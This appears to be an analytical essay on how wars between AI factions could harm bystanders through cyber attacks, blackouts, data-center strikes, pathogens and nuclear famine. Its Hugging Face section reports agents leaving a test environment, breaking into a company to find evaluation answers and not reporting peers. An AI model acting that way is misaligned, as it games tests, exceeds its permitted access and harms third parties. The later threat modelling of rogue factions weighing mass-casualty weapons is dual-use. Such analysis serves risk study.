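The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has the best public measurements of AI models' skill at cyber attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, set in a fictional research company, and did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

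The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 such attacks.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and some Windows protections were off. The lack of active defenders matters more for attacks on a rival AI faction, which would presumably watch its own network closely, than for attacks that reach bystanders.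 A small clinic has nobody watching its network overnight, and its software is often older than anything in Zero Energy.

Attackers already use AI agents to launch more attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Cheap agents had made it worthwhile to attack more organizations that had neglected basic security.

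Faster attacks give bystanders less time to protect themselves. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within about 90 minutes, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Most website owners had not yet read the warning. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attacks. Defending AI agents would also react faster, and some of their reactions could hurt people. An agent that suspects an intrusion might cut every outside connection within seconds, including the one a hospital uses to fetch its records.

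Self-copying code could become harder to stop. NotPetya had a fixed set of methods for spreading, so a machine closed to all of them was safe. An AI agent directing the spread could look for another way in, much as the models in AISI's test built and repaired their own tools. Hardware still limits this somewhat, because the strongest models need specialized chips that office computers don't have. An agent would probably control simpler code remotely, and cutting the connection would end that control.

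Such an attack may also be difficult to end. The agents in Anthropic's experiment often deleted their malicious code after making a truce, which was possible because they shared one small machine. Two factions that had released code across the internet might sincerely agree to stop and still be unable to find all the copies. One solution is to build an expiry date into the code before releasing it, as Stuxnet's creators did.

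### The attack on Hugging Face

A group of agents may also harm an outsider because it owns something they want. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems, with the models' usual refusals weakened. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they got in on 11 July and the company shut them out two days later. The evaluation organization METR later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

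The agents were cooperating with one another and Hugging Face was not their rival, so this was a theft rather than spillover from a fight. But AI factions at war would have many more reasons to steal from outsiders, because a university's computing cluster or a supplier's passwords could help one of them win.

The harm was limited. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and some source code, but Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users. Many developers download software from the company, so tampering could have spread the damage widely.

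The attack also involved at least one other outsider, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had launched the attack from a computer this customer rented. Modal said that nobody had compromised its own infrastructure. The customer had left an opening that the agents used.

Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it. It announced the break-in on 16 July and went to the police, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the intruders were its own models. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI didn't know either until it saw the announcement. If the victim had been an AI faction that answered attacks automatically, it might have struck back at the rented computer, whose owner had nothing to do with the attack, or at whichever rival it already suspected. A third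 faction could also stage an attack to start a war between two others.

None of the 700 agents is known to have tried to report or stop the attack. Anderson notes that some reasoned they should continue because their peers were already doing it. He also thinks the agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their behavior may be weak evidence of how a typical agent would treat an outsider.

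### Repairs and precise attacks

AI also helps the people who fix software. In a speech quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. If defenders find most of the flaws first, attackers will have fewer to exploit, and code that escapes its target will not spread as far. The PHP flaws partly support this view, since researchers found and reported them with AI, and without the leak most people might never have noticed the repair.

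A fix protects only those who install it, as NotPetya's victims discovered. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are mostly political. A hospital, for example, can't restart its servers without consulting the wards. An AI faction that controls its own machines could repair them in minutes without consulting anyone. Factions would then be the best-protected parties in the conflict, and code good enough to break into one of them would easily break into a hospital's systems. Better repair tools may therefore protect people in peacetime but still leave them badly exposed in a war between factions.

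More hopefully, skilled attackers may do less damage beyond their targets. States spent years preparing Stuxnet, and capable agents might soon achieve similar precision in days. Factions would have reasons to want that precision, because stray code could reveal their plans, break networks they use themselves, or bring new enemies into the war.

This is most plausible if each faction keeps to its own data centers. If a faction hides on thousands of rented or stolen computers, as the agents did on the Modal customer's machine, even a careful attacker can't remove it without touching other people's property. Skill also doesn't make an attacker careful, since the hackers who wrote NotPetya were very capable and still released it.

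## Power grids, data centers and supply chains as shared targets

Factions could also attack the power stations, data centers and factories that a rival's computers depend on. Many of these are dual-use objects, meaning they serve both a fighting force and civilians. Power stations are the standard example, since one station may power both an army's radar and a maternity ward.

The laws of war let an attacker destroy a dual-use object if the military gain is definite and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with that gain. People judge that balance very differently. In a 1991 press report archived by Global Policy Forum, US defense secretary Dick Cheney called every target in the bombing of Iraq "perfectly legitimate." Before the 2003 invasion, Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch cited the destruction of Iraq's electrical system as an example of "what must not happen again,"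 according to Global Policy Forum's *Avoid Harm To Iraqi Civilians, Says Rights Group*.

The case for worrying about AI factions has four steps:

1. A faction at war will attack what its rival runs on.
2. AI systems run on electricity, chips, cooling and networks.
3. People depend on much of the same equipment.
4. So a war between factions will probably deprive people of things they need to live, even if neither side wants that.

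According to Griffith's *Attacking Electrical Power*, military planners have considered electricity a critical target in every war since World War II. AI factions would have even more reason to attack it, because an army can fight for weeks on diesel and stored ammunition, but the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city and are useless without it.

### What fails in a long blackout

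Data centers have batteries and diesel generators, commonly with fuel for a day or two, so an attacker would need to keep the power off for longer than that to shut one down. Hospitals and waterworks tend to have similar or smaller reserves. An outage long enough to stop a well-prepared data center is therefore long enough to stop many of a city's essential services, and everyone would be trying to buy the same diesel.

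Water is one of the first services to fail when a city loses power. Electric pumps fill the tanks and towers that supply the city, and without them the tanks drain, often within a day. Tall buildings lose water sooner. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how the city's 2003 blackout stopped elevators and the pumps that lift drinking water in buildings of more than six floors. Sewage works also need power, and when they stop, raw sewage flows into rivers that other towns may drink from.

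When the power goes out, hospitals switch to generators, but many patients are at home. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment. These people go to the hospital when their batteries run down, at about the time the hospital begins to ration generator fuel.

In a blackout lasting several days, food in refrigerators spoils within a day or so. Shops hold only a few days' stock, and the trucks that restock them need filling stations, whose pumps are electric. Card terminals and cash machines also fail, so people may be unable to pay for the food that remains. In 2011 the German parliament's office for technology assessment studied such a blackout and concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer supply the population with essentials.

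How long a power outage lasts depends a great deal on large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again for cities. The biggest weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers design each one for a particular site, wind its copper coils partly by hand, and need a special steel that few mills make. American utilities that ordered one in 2024 faced a wait of roughly 80 to 210 weeks. Few spares exist, and one built for a different voltage may not fit.

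A power grid can keep running after a few losses. In April 2013, rifle fire disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, which helps supply Silicon Valley. Operators avoided a blackout by rerouting power, though repairs took 27 days. A faction that wanted a lasting blackout would need to hit many substations at once, and well-coordinated AI agents might be good at that.

### How many people short blackouts kill

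The August 2003 blackout cut power to about 55 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that deaths in New York City rose by 122% from accidents and 25% from disease, or about 90 extra deaths in total. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs on frail people.

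The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people for about ten hours. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths that week with a forecast based on the previous 15 years. It found 167 extra deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, but no clear increase in Portugal. Officials had attributed only seven deaths in Spain to the blackout.

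Even the Spanish result is uncertain. Over the full week, the excess was no longer distinguishable from zero, possibly because the blackout hastened the deaths of very frail people by only a few days. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and found a similar excess of 147 deaths, but it was not statistically significant. The two teams also disagree about which age group was most affected.

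Spain's blackout was close to a best case, because the weather was mild and the power came back the same day. The outages in Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017 did more harm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that nursing home residents whose homes lost power had roughly 25% higher mortality within a week than residents whose homes did not. At 30 days the difference was about 10%.

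### The bombing of Iraq's grid

Iraq in 1991 is the best-studied case of an enemy deliberately destroying a modern country's power supply. Griffith (1994), in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, counted 19 main generating stations that could produce 9,500 megawatts, nearly twice peak demand. American aircraft first dropped metallic material that short-circuited power stations. They then flew 215 sorties against 28 plants, and the national grid was down within the first week, according to Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016).

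CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, quotes researchers who surveyed the country later that year and found that direct damage was only "a minor factor" in the failure of water and sewage systems. The main causes were unreliable electricity and a lack of spare parts and chlorine.

The most influential estimate of the deaths comes from *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Daponte, 1993). The paper attributes about 3,500 civilian deaths directly to the fighting and about 111,000 deaths in 1991 to its later effects on health. Around 70,000 of the 111,000 were children under 15. If these figures are right, about 32 people died from the loss of services for every civilian killed directly in the fighting.

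Daponte counted the direct deaths from eyewitness and government reports, but had to calculate the later ones. The same research team had surveyed Iraqi mothers and put infant mortality after the war at 93 per 1,000 births. Daponte estimated that it would have been about 37 without the war, then used standard tables to estimate death rates at all other ages from infant mortality. The total therefore includes roughly 41,000 deaths of people past infancy that were estimated rather than counted, and any error in the infant mortality figure would carry through to that estimate.

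There probably was such an error. The US Census Bureau had assumed higher mortality before the war and lower mortality after it, and put the later deaths at 70,000. In 2006 the demographer Tim Dyson still defended the survey Daponte used in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*, arguing that child mortality had risen sharply. He changed his mind after two newer surveys showed no such rise, as he explained in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009). In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017), Dyson and Cetorelli conclude from three later surveys that child mortality rose only slightly in 1991. They think the earlier survey understated mortality before the war and overstated it afterwards. That survey also recorded the steepest rise in the Kurdish north, where families were fleeing Saddam Hussein's army, and the loss of electricity can't explain much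 of that rise.

A working group of the UN's inquiry into its oil-for-food program gave a lower estimate of 45,000 to 68,000 excess child deaths from 1991 through 1996. Even the low end averages 7,500 a year, about twice the number of civilians who died directly in the war. The later deaths therefore probably outnumbered the direct ones, but Daponte's ratio of 32 to 1 is not safe to use as a forecast.

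Sanctions make the effects of the bombing even harder to isolate. The UN had restricted Iraq's trade since August 1990, and IPPNW (2023), an association of physicians against nuclear war, describes how this hindered the repair of power stations, waterworks and clinics. Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, writes that separating the effects of war from those of sanctions "can be impossible." Bombs damaged the grid, and a shortage of parts then prevented its repair. This combination may be more instructive than either part alone, because a war between AI factions could easily both damage equipment and disrupt the trade needed to replace it.

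### Ukraine

Russia began large strikes on Ukraine's grid on 10 October 2022, and on 23 November they cut power to most of the country. In the spring of 2024, missiles and drones knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. In January 2026, strikes left nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, about half the city's total, without heating in severe cold, and the mayor urged people to leave if they could.

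Russia's strikes on Ukraine are a doubtful example of collateral harm, because they seem to have been intended at least partly to cause suffering. The Belarusian news site Zerkalo quotes a Russian statement from the first winter that Ukraine could end its people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over the strikes. The charges include both attacking civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm, so the whole case did not have to depend on one account of Russia's intent.

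The war in Ukraine is better evidence about repair than about deaths from lack of power, for which there seems to be no reliable count. Ukrainian engineers have repeatedly restored power with donated transformers and electricity imported from the European Union, and after more than three years of attacks the country still has a working, if badly damaged, grid. People attacked by an AI faction might not have undamaged neighboring countries to provide such help.

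### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The widely repeated claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans comes from a novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*. At a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy, for instance from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, that can damage electrical equipment), Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the book's manuscript, in which 90% of the population is dead within a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on the subject, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was in the right range, because about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy.

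The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, before it had power stations. But that was its population, not the number of people its land could feed, and crop yields have risen several times over since then. On the other hand, Americans in 1860 had horses, wells and practice at farming. Graham was making a rough guess at a hearing, and campaigners have often repeated it as if the commission had calculated it.

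Real blackouts suggest far lower figures. At the rate of New York's 90 deaths in two days, a year-long blackout would kill about 16,000 people, or 0.2% of the city's eight million. That surely understates the danger, because two days is too short for anyone to starve. Puerto Rico is a better test, because Hurricane Maria destroyed its grid in September 2017 and some homes had no power for about eleven months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the first five months or so, about 0.1% of the population.

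However, Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside, and most customers got their power back long before the last ones did. The 90% figure assumes a whole country with no repair and no help. That assumption is far-fetched for a storm, but less so for a war between AI factions that covers several continents and in which each side destroys whatever the other might use. The figure is probably best read as a guess about the worst case, far above anything that has been observed.

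### The strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Data centers have become dual-use objects too. In the first days of March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone strike near a third in Bahrain damaged it, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

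Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The military does run some of its work, including Anthropic's AI, on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

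The data center attacks disrupted civilian services. About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The ride-hailing company Careem and the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay reported outages, and customers of Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank could not reach the banks' call centers, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*.

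AWS divides a region into separate groups of buildings, called availability zones, so that one can take over if another burns down. Many of these companies had prepared for a failure, but the drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, which defeated the usual backup plans, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Engineers who plan for accidents can treat two fires as very unlikely to coincide, but an enemy can deliberately attack two zones at the same time.

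In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then, most customers had moved elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach.

The known losses were money, records and convenience, and they were minor compared with a failed water supply. But a hospital or an ambulance service can rent the same servers as a food delivery app. If a faction's software ran in the same data centers, a rival would have the same reason to attack them as Iran did.

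### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists want states to threaten attacks on AI infrastructure to prevent greater harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could dominate that power or escape control. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

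Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ladder of actions that starts with spying and then moves to covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. The next steps are open cyber attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. At the top, states attack many data centers at once or threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that nobody goes that far. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to develop better cyber attacks to avoid them. They also don't expect a state to escape the threat by burying its data centers, which would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

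How much an attack on a data center harms people nearby depends largely on what shares its power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centers in remote places, as they did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire. This would protect people from explosions and fires, but it would do less to protect their electricity. A data center in a desert may draw on the same grid as a city 300 kilometers away, and the escalation ladder includes the data center's power plants as targets from the stage of open cyber attacks onwards. Remote sites would protect people much better if each had its own power plant that served nobody else.

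Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to allow inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers. The Gulf strikes show that this distinction could be hard to act on, since one company's machines ran both military work and taxi bookings.

If the threats work, nobody loses power and the people near the data centers are safer than they would be in an unrestrained race, but if they fail, each state will have spent years preparing to attack the other's power stations. The proposal also concerns governments, which have citizens to protect and can talk to one another. An AI faction spread over hundreds of sites would be harder to disable with one careful act of sabotage than a single training run, so its rival might escalate quickly.

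### Chips

Chip factories are another shared target, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention that insiders could sabotage them by tampering. Taiwan makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, so a few strikes there could slow every faction's growth for years.

Destroying a factory that makes advanced chips would hurt people more slowly than a blackout. A shortage of much simpler chips in 2021 kept carmakers from building several million vehicles, and hardly anyone died as a result. A longer and wider shortage would affect medical scanners, phone networks and the control equipment that power companies need for repairs. But destroying a chip factory doesn't stop the machines a rival already has, so a faction that expected a short war would have little reason to attack one.

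### Reasons to leave the grid standing

Factions that share a grid have a selfish reason to protect it. The Iberian blackout spread across two countries within seconds, so an attacker with servers in Portugal would hesitate to bring down a substation in Spain. The less the attacker depends on the grid, the weaker this restraint is. If one side has enough backup fuel for two weeks and the other has enough for two days, the first might be willing to cut power to both.

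Large data centers often have their own substations, so an attacker might also be able to shut one down by destroying its substation, which would leave most homes with power. A faction indifferent to human harm would choose whichever attack was easier or more certain to work. That would probably be the substation if the rival ran in one big building, but it might well be a citywide blackout if the rival was hidden in thousands of offices.

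A faction may gain more by capturing a rival's equipment than by destroying it. Computing capacity is scarce, as Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, stressed to Haranas after the Gulf strikes. Seizing a rival's data center would give the faction both its chips and its power supply. Cutting off a city's electricity would make a data center that depends on the same grid less useful to capture.

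People can still lose a power plant's electricity when the plant is captured rather than destroyed. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Its reactors stopped supplying the grid that September, and Ukraine lost a plant that had produced about a fifth of its electricity. An AI faction could keep a captured plant running but send all the electricity to its own machines.

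AI systems and people may also come to share less infrastructure. Developers already build gas turbines beside some data centers because the public grid can't provide power soon enough. After the Gulf strikes, the UAE began to consider putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If every faction had its own power plants, cables and factories, an attack on a rival would no longer have to disrupt a city's water supply.

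But a faction with its own power supply would lose nothing if the public grid failed. If its rival still relied on that grid, the faction would have a strong selfish reason to destroy it. The most dangerous time for people may therefore be the transition, when some factions have separated from the public grid and others have not. Even afterwards the separation might be incomplete, since a gas turbine beside a data center often burns fuel from the same pipeline that supplies people's homes.

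## Weapons that harm people and machines unequally

A war between AI factions could hurt people even if the factions shared no equipment with them, because some weapons kill people but leave computers running. Machines don't breathe, eat or catch diseases. Unequal vulnerability here means that the same weapon harms one kind of being far more than another.

Human armies have also sought weapons with unequal effects. In the late 1970s the United States planned to deploy neutron bombs, small nuclear weapons that release more of their energy as radiation and less as blast. Planners wanted to kill Soviet tank crews without flattening the West German towns around them. Critics complained that the bomb would kill people and spare property, which in a war between AI factions would include the computers the AIs run on.

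| Weapon | People | Electronics | Industry that machines need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Illness and death, possibly worldwide | No direct effect | Slows or stops as workers fall ill or stay home |
| Chemical agents | Death and injury near the release | Little effect, though some agents corrode metal | Closes locally until cleanup |
| Nuclear blast and heat | Death and burns | Destruction, unless well buried | Destruction near the explosion |
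| Nuclear radiation | Often fatal at about 4 gray | Ordinary chips often survive ten times as much | Workers can't enter contaminated sites |
| Lost sunlight after nuclear war | Crop failure and famine | Less solar power | Loses workers to hunger |
| Electromagnetic pulse | No direct injury | Damage to unshielded equipment | Blackouts and failed controls |

### Disease, poison and radiation

Of these weapons, pathogens have the most unequal effects, because an epidemic can harm machines only by affecting the people who maintain them. During the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, data centers kept running with reduced staff, while many car factories closed for weeks. Chemical agents are nearly as unequal in their effects but don't spread from person to person. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, while the trains mainly needed cleaning.

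Nuclear blast harms people and machines much more equally. Most data centers are large, lightly built halls, and an explosion that wrecks the surrounding offices would probably wreck the servers too. However, a faction can keep copies of its software in other places, an advantage the technicians in the building don't have.

People and machines differ more clearly in how much radiation they can withstand. Without medical care, a dose of about 4 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) over a short time kills roughly half the people who receive it. Ordinary commercial chips vary widely but tend to fail somewhere between 50 and 300 gray, and chips hardened for satellites commonly tolerate 1,000 gray or more. These chip figures are for doses accumulated over time. A sudden burst close to an explosion can disrupt a chip at a much lower dose, but the blast would usually destroy a chip that close anyway.

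The difference therefore matters most for fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind. Its radiation weakens roughly tenfold with every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour. A data center under the dust might keep running if nothing broke, while anyone who stayed outdoors nearby could receive a fatal dose.

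### Famine after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war might kill most of its victims far from any explosion. In a nuclear winter, soot rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and can dim the sun for years. In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve as a result. The table gives three of the team's cases.

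| War | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In these cases, 9 to 15 people starve for each person the explosions kill. After the largest war, calories from major crops fall by about 90% within three or four years. Countries at middle and high northern latitudes suffer most, whether or not they fought.

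The totals depend heavily on what the survivors do. The Rutgers team assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world, everyone could survive even the 500-weapon war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* also stresses adaptation, particularly "resilient foods" that could replace part of the lost harvest. Sharing food and producing resilient foods both require ships, factories and electricity, which a war between AI factions might also have destroyed.

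The largest scientific dispute is about the soot. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review for the US Congress, found major uncertainty at every step from explosion to famine. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and models can't yet reliably predict how high the smoke would rise. The review also criticized earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its scenario for a war between major powers has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the Rutgers team's 4,400.

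Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists' opinions on the subject divide sharply by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross clearly sides with the first group and accuses the laboratories of failing to work with them. Both groups largely agree that the climate would cool substantially if enough soot rose high enough.

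Even if the Rutgers estimate of famine deaths from the biggest war were ten times too high, about 530 million people would starve, more than the explosions would kill.

Computers would survive the dark years fairly well. Solar panels would produce much less power, but reactors and gas turbines don't need sunlight, and cold air makes servers easier to cool. A faction would suffer mainly from losing whatever human labor it still used.

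### Electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics, so it seems at first to harm machines more than people. The Space Review points out that the high-altitude explosion that produces one is too distant to kill anybody by blast or heat. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out more than 300 streetlights in Honolulu, 900 miles away, according to HDIAC, a US military information center.

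The pulse has three parts, described in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), a summary of work by the American power industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The first part arrives within billionths of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per meter where it is strongest on the ground. Wires pick it up like antennas and carry it into electronic equipment. The second part resembles a nearby lightning strike, and EPRI expects it not to harm the grid. The third is far weaker, at tens of volts per kilometer, but it affects long power lines much as a severe solar storm does and can bring down the grid's voltage.

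EPRI spent three years testing equipment with 63 American utilities. It concluded that the first part of an electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics at substations and the third part could black out a region, but that widespread damage to large transformers, which take a long time to replace, was unlikely. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* adds that the research does not support warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years.

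Critics in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) fear that governments will protect the grid too little if they rely on EPRI's report. They think the third part of the pulse could reach 85 volts per kilometer, whereas EPRI used 35 in its final analysis. EPRI also studied only the transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warns against thinking that EPRI has solved the problem, since a real pulse "would hit everything."

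People would still be among the main victims, because a long blackout could kill many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* quotes a warning about this from the commission that Graham chaired.

An AI faction might be better protected from an electromagnetic pulse than the public is. In EPRI's tests, a control building with metal on all six sides shielded the equipment inside well enough. A faction could put its servers in metal rooms, fit filters to the cables and generate its own power. Nobody can do that for every pump, pharmacy and traffic light in a city. A pulse would hurt an unprepared faction badly, but it could hurt the public more than it hurts a prepared faction.

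### What deters states and might not deter factions

No two states have fought a nuclear war with each other, partly because their own people would die in it. In the 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union would not attack if it expected to lose roughly a fifth to a quarter of its population and half of its industry in return. An AI faction would presumably want to keep its industry, but if it was indifferent to people, the threat to the population would not deter it.

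Nuclear winter gives states another reason for restraint. Ross recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that a country could destroy its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, suffer hardly any retaliation, and still starve because smoke blocked the sunlight. Researchers call this "self-assured destruction." An AI faction with its own reactors wouldn't starve. Sagan's argument has probably never restrained governments much, though. They had avoided nuclear war for decades before anyone made it, and the United States still maintains the ability to strike first.

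The point is probably stronger for biological weapons. Most states have renounced them by treaty, partly because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, but such a disease could not infect machines.

A small example shows how much can depend on whether a weapon's user counts human deaths as a loss. Suppose that winning a war is worth 100 to either a government or an AI faction, and losing is worth nothing. A weapon raises the user's chance of victory from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10. Equipment and other losses come to 4. The weapon also kills many of the people on the user's side, which the government counts as a loss of 50.

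- For the government, the result is 10 − 4 − 50 = −44, so the weapon stays in storage.
- For an indifferent faction, it is 10 − 4 − 0 = 6, so the weapon is worth using.

Nothing about the weapon or the war has changed between the two lines. (The rules of Payne's war games also left out this cost.)

In this example, even a weak concern for people might prevent a great deal of harm, so long as the military gain was small. The faction would hold back if it gave human deaths just over 12% of the weight the government gives them, because 12% of 50 is 6. If the weapon made victory certain, the gain would be 50 and the faction would need to give them over 92% of that weight.

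Threatening to release a disease in return would not deter such a faction either, because it has nothing to fear from disease. Its rival would have to threaten the faction's machines, as in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for states. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes peace as stable when each of two self-preserving parties knows that the other can destroy it. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an AI system outside human control might be impossible to deter. That seems too strong for a faction whose hardware sits in a few known buildings, but it could be right about one with copies hidden in thousands of places.

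If threats against machines do work, they could steer factions toward weapons that mostly kill people. Each faction would have good reason to avoid attacking the other's hardware, since that invites the same in return, but much less reason to avoid these weapons.

### Why a faction would attack people at all

A weapon that harms people but not machines seems a strange choice against an AI rival. In the example, the weapon was worth using only because it raised the chance of victory by ten percentage points. A disease doesn't damage servers, so it would have to produce that gain in some other way.

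An AI system could have a motive to attack people if a rival depended on them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AI systems outside human control could hire people to do physical work and to guard their hardware with weapons. A rival might also be allied with a government, or need engineers to keep its power plants running. Killing or disabling these people would weaken the rival. A contagious disease used against them would also infect people who had never worked for any faction.

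Attacking a rival AI faction by starting an epidemic makes sense only if the attacker depends on people less than its rival does. An epidemic gains the attacker nothing if neither faction needs human workers, and it weakens both if they need them equally. The danger is greatest when one faction has robots to run its power plants and factories and the other still relies on people. A weapon that stays in one place, such as a chemical agent, could also harm one faction more than the other if their workers lived in different countries.

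A faction could use nuclear weapons without any of this reasoning, simply to destroy a rival's data centers, and the famine would follow as a side effect. This is possibly the largest collateral harm that any existing weapon could cause.

### Disease in a world with both rogue and human-controlled AI

The rival that depends most on people would be an AI system that people still control. Bengio and colleagues consider a world in which some AI systems are under human control and others are rogue, and all of them are more capable than humans. They doubt that the controlled systems would protect everyone, because a single rogue system could choose a form of attack that is very hard to defend against.

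One example is a contagious and lethal virus that an attacker prepares in secret. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it, which could take months or years. Many would die in the meantime, and the attacker could release more viruses before the first vaccine was ready.

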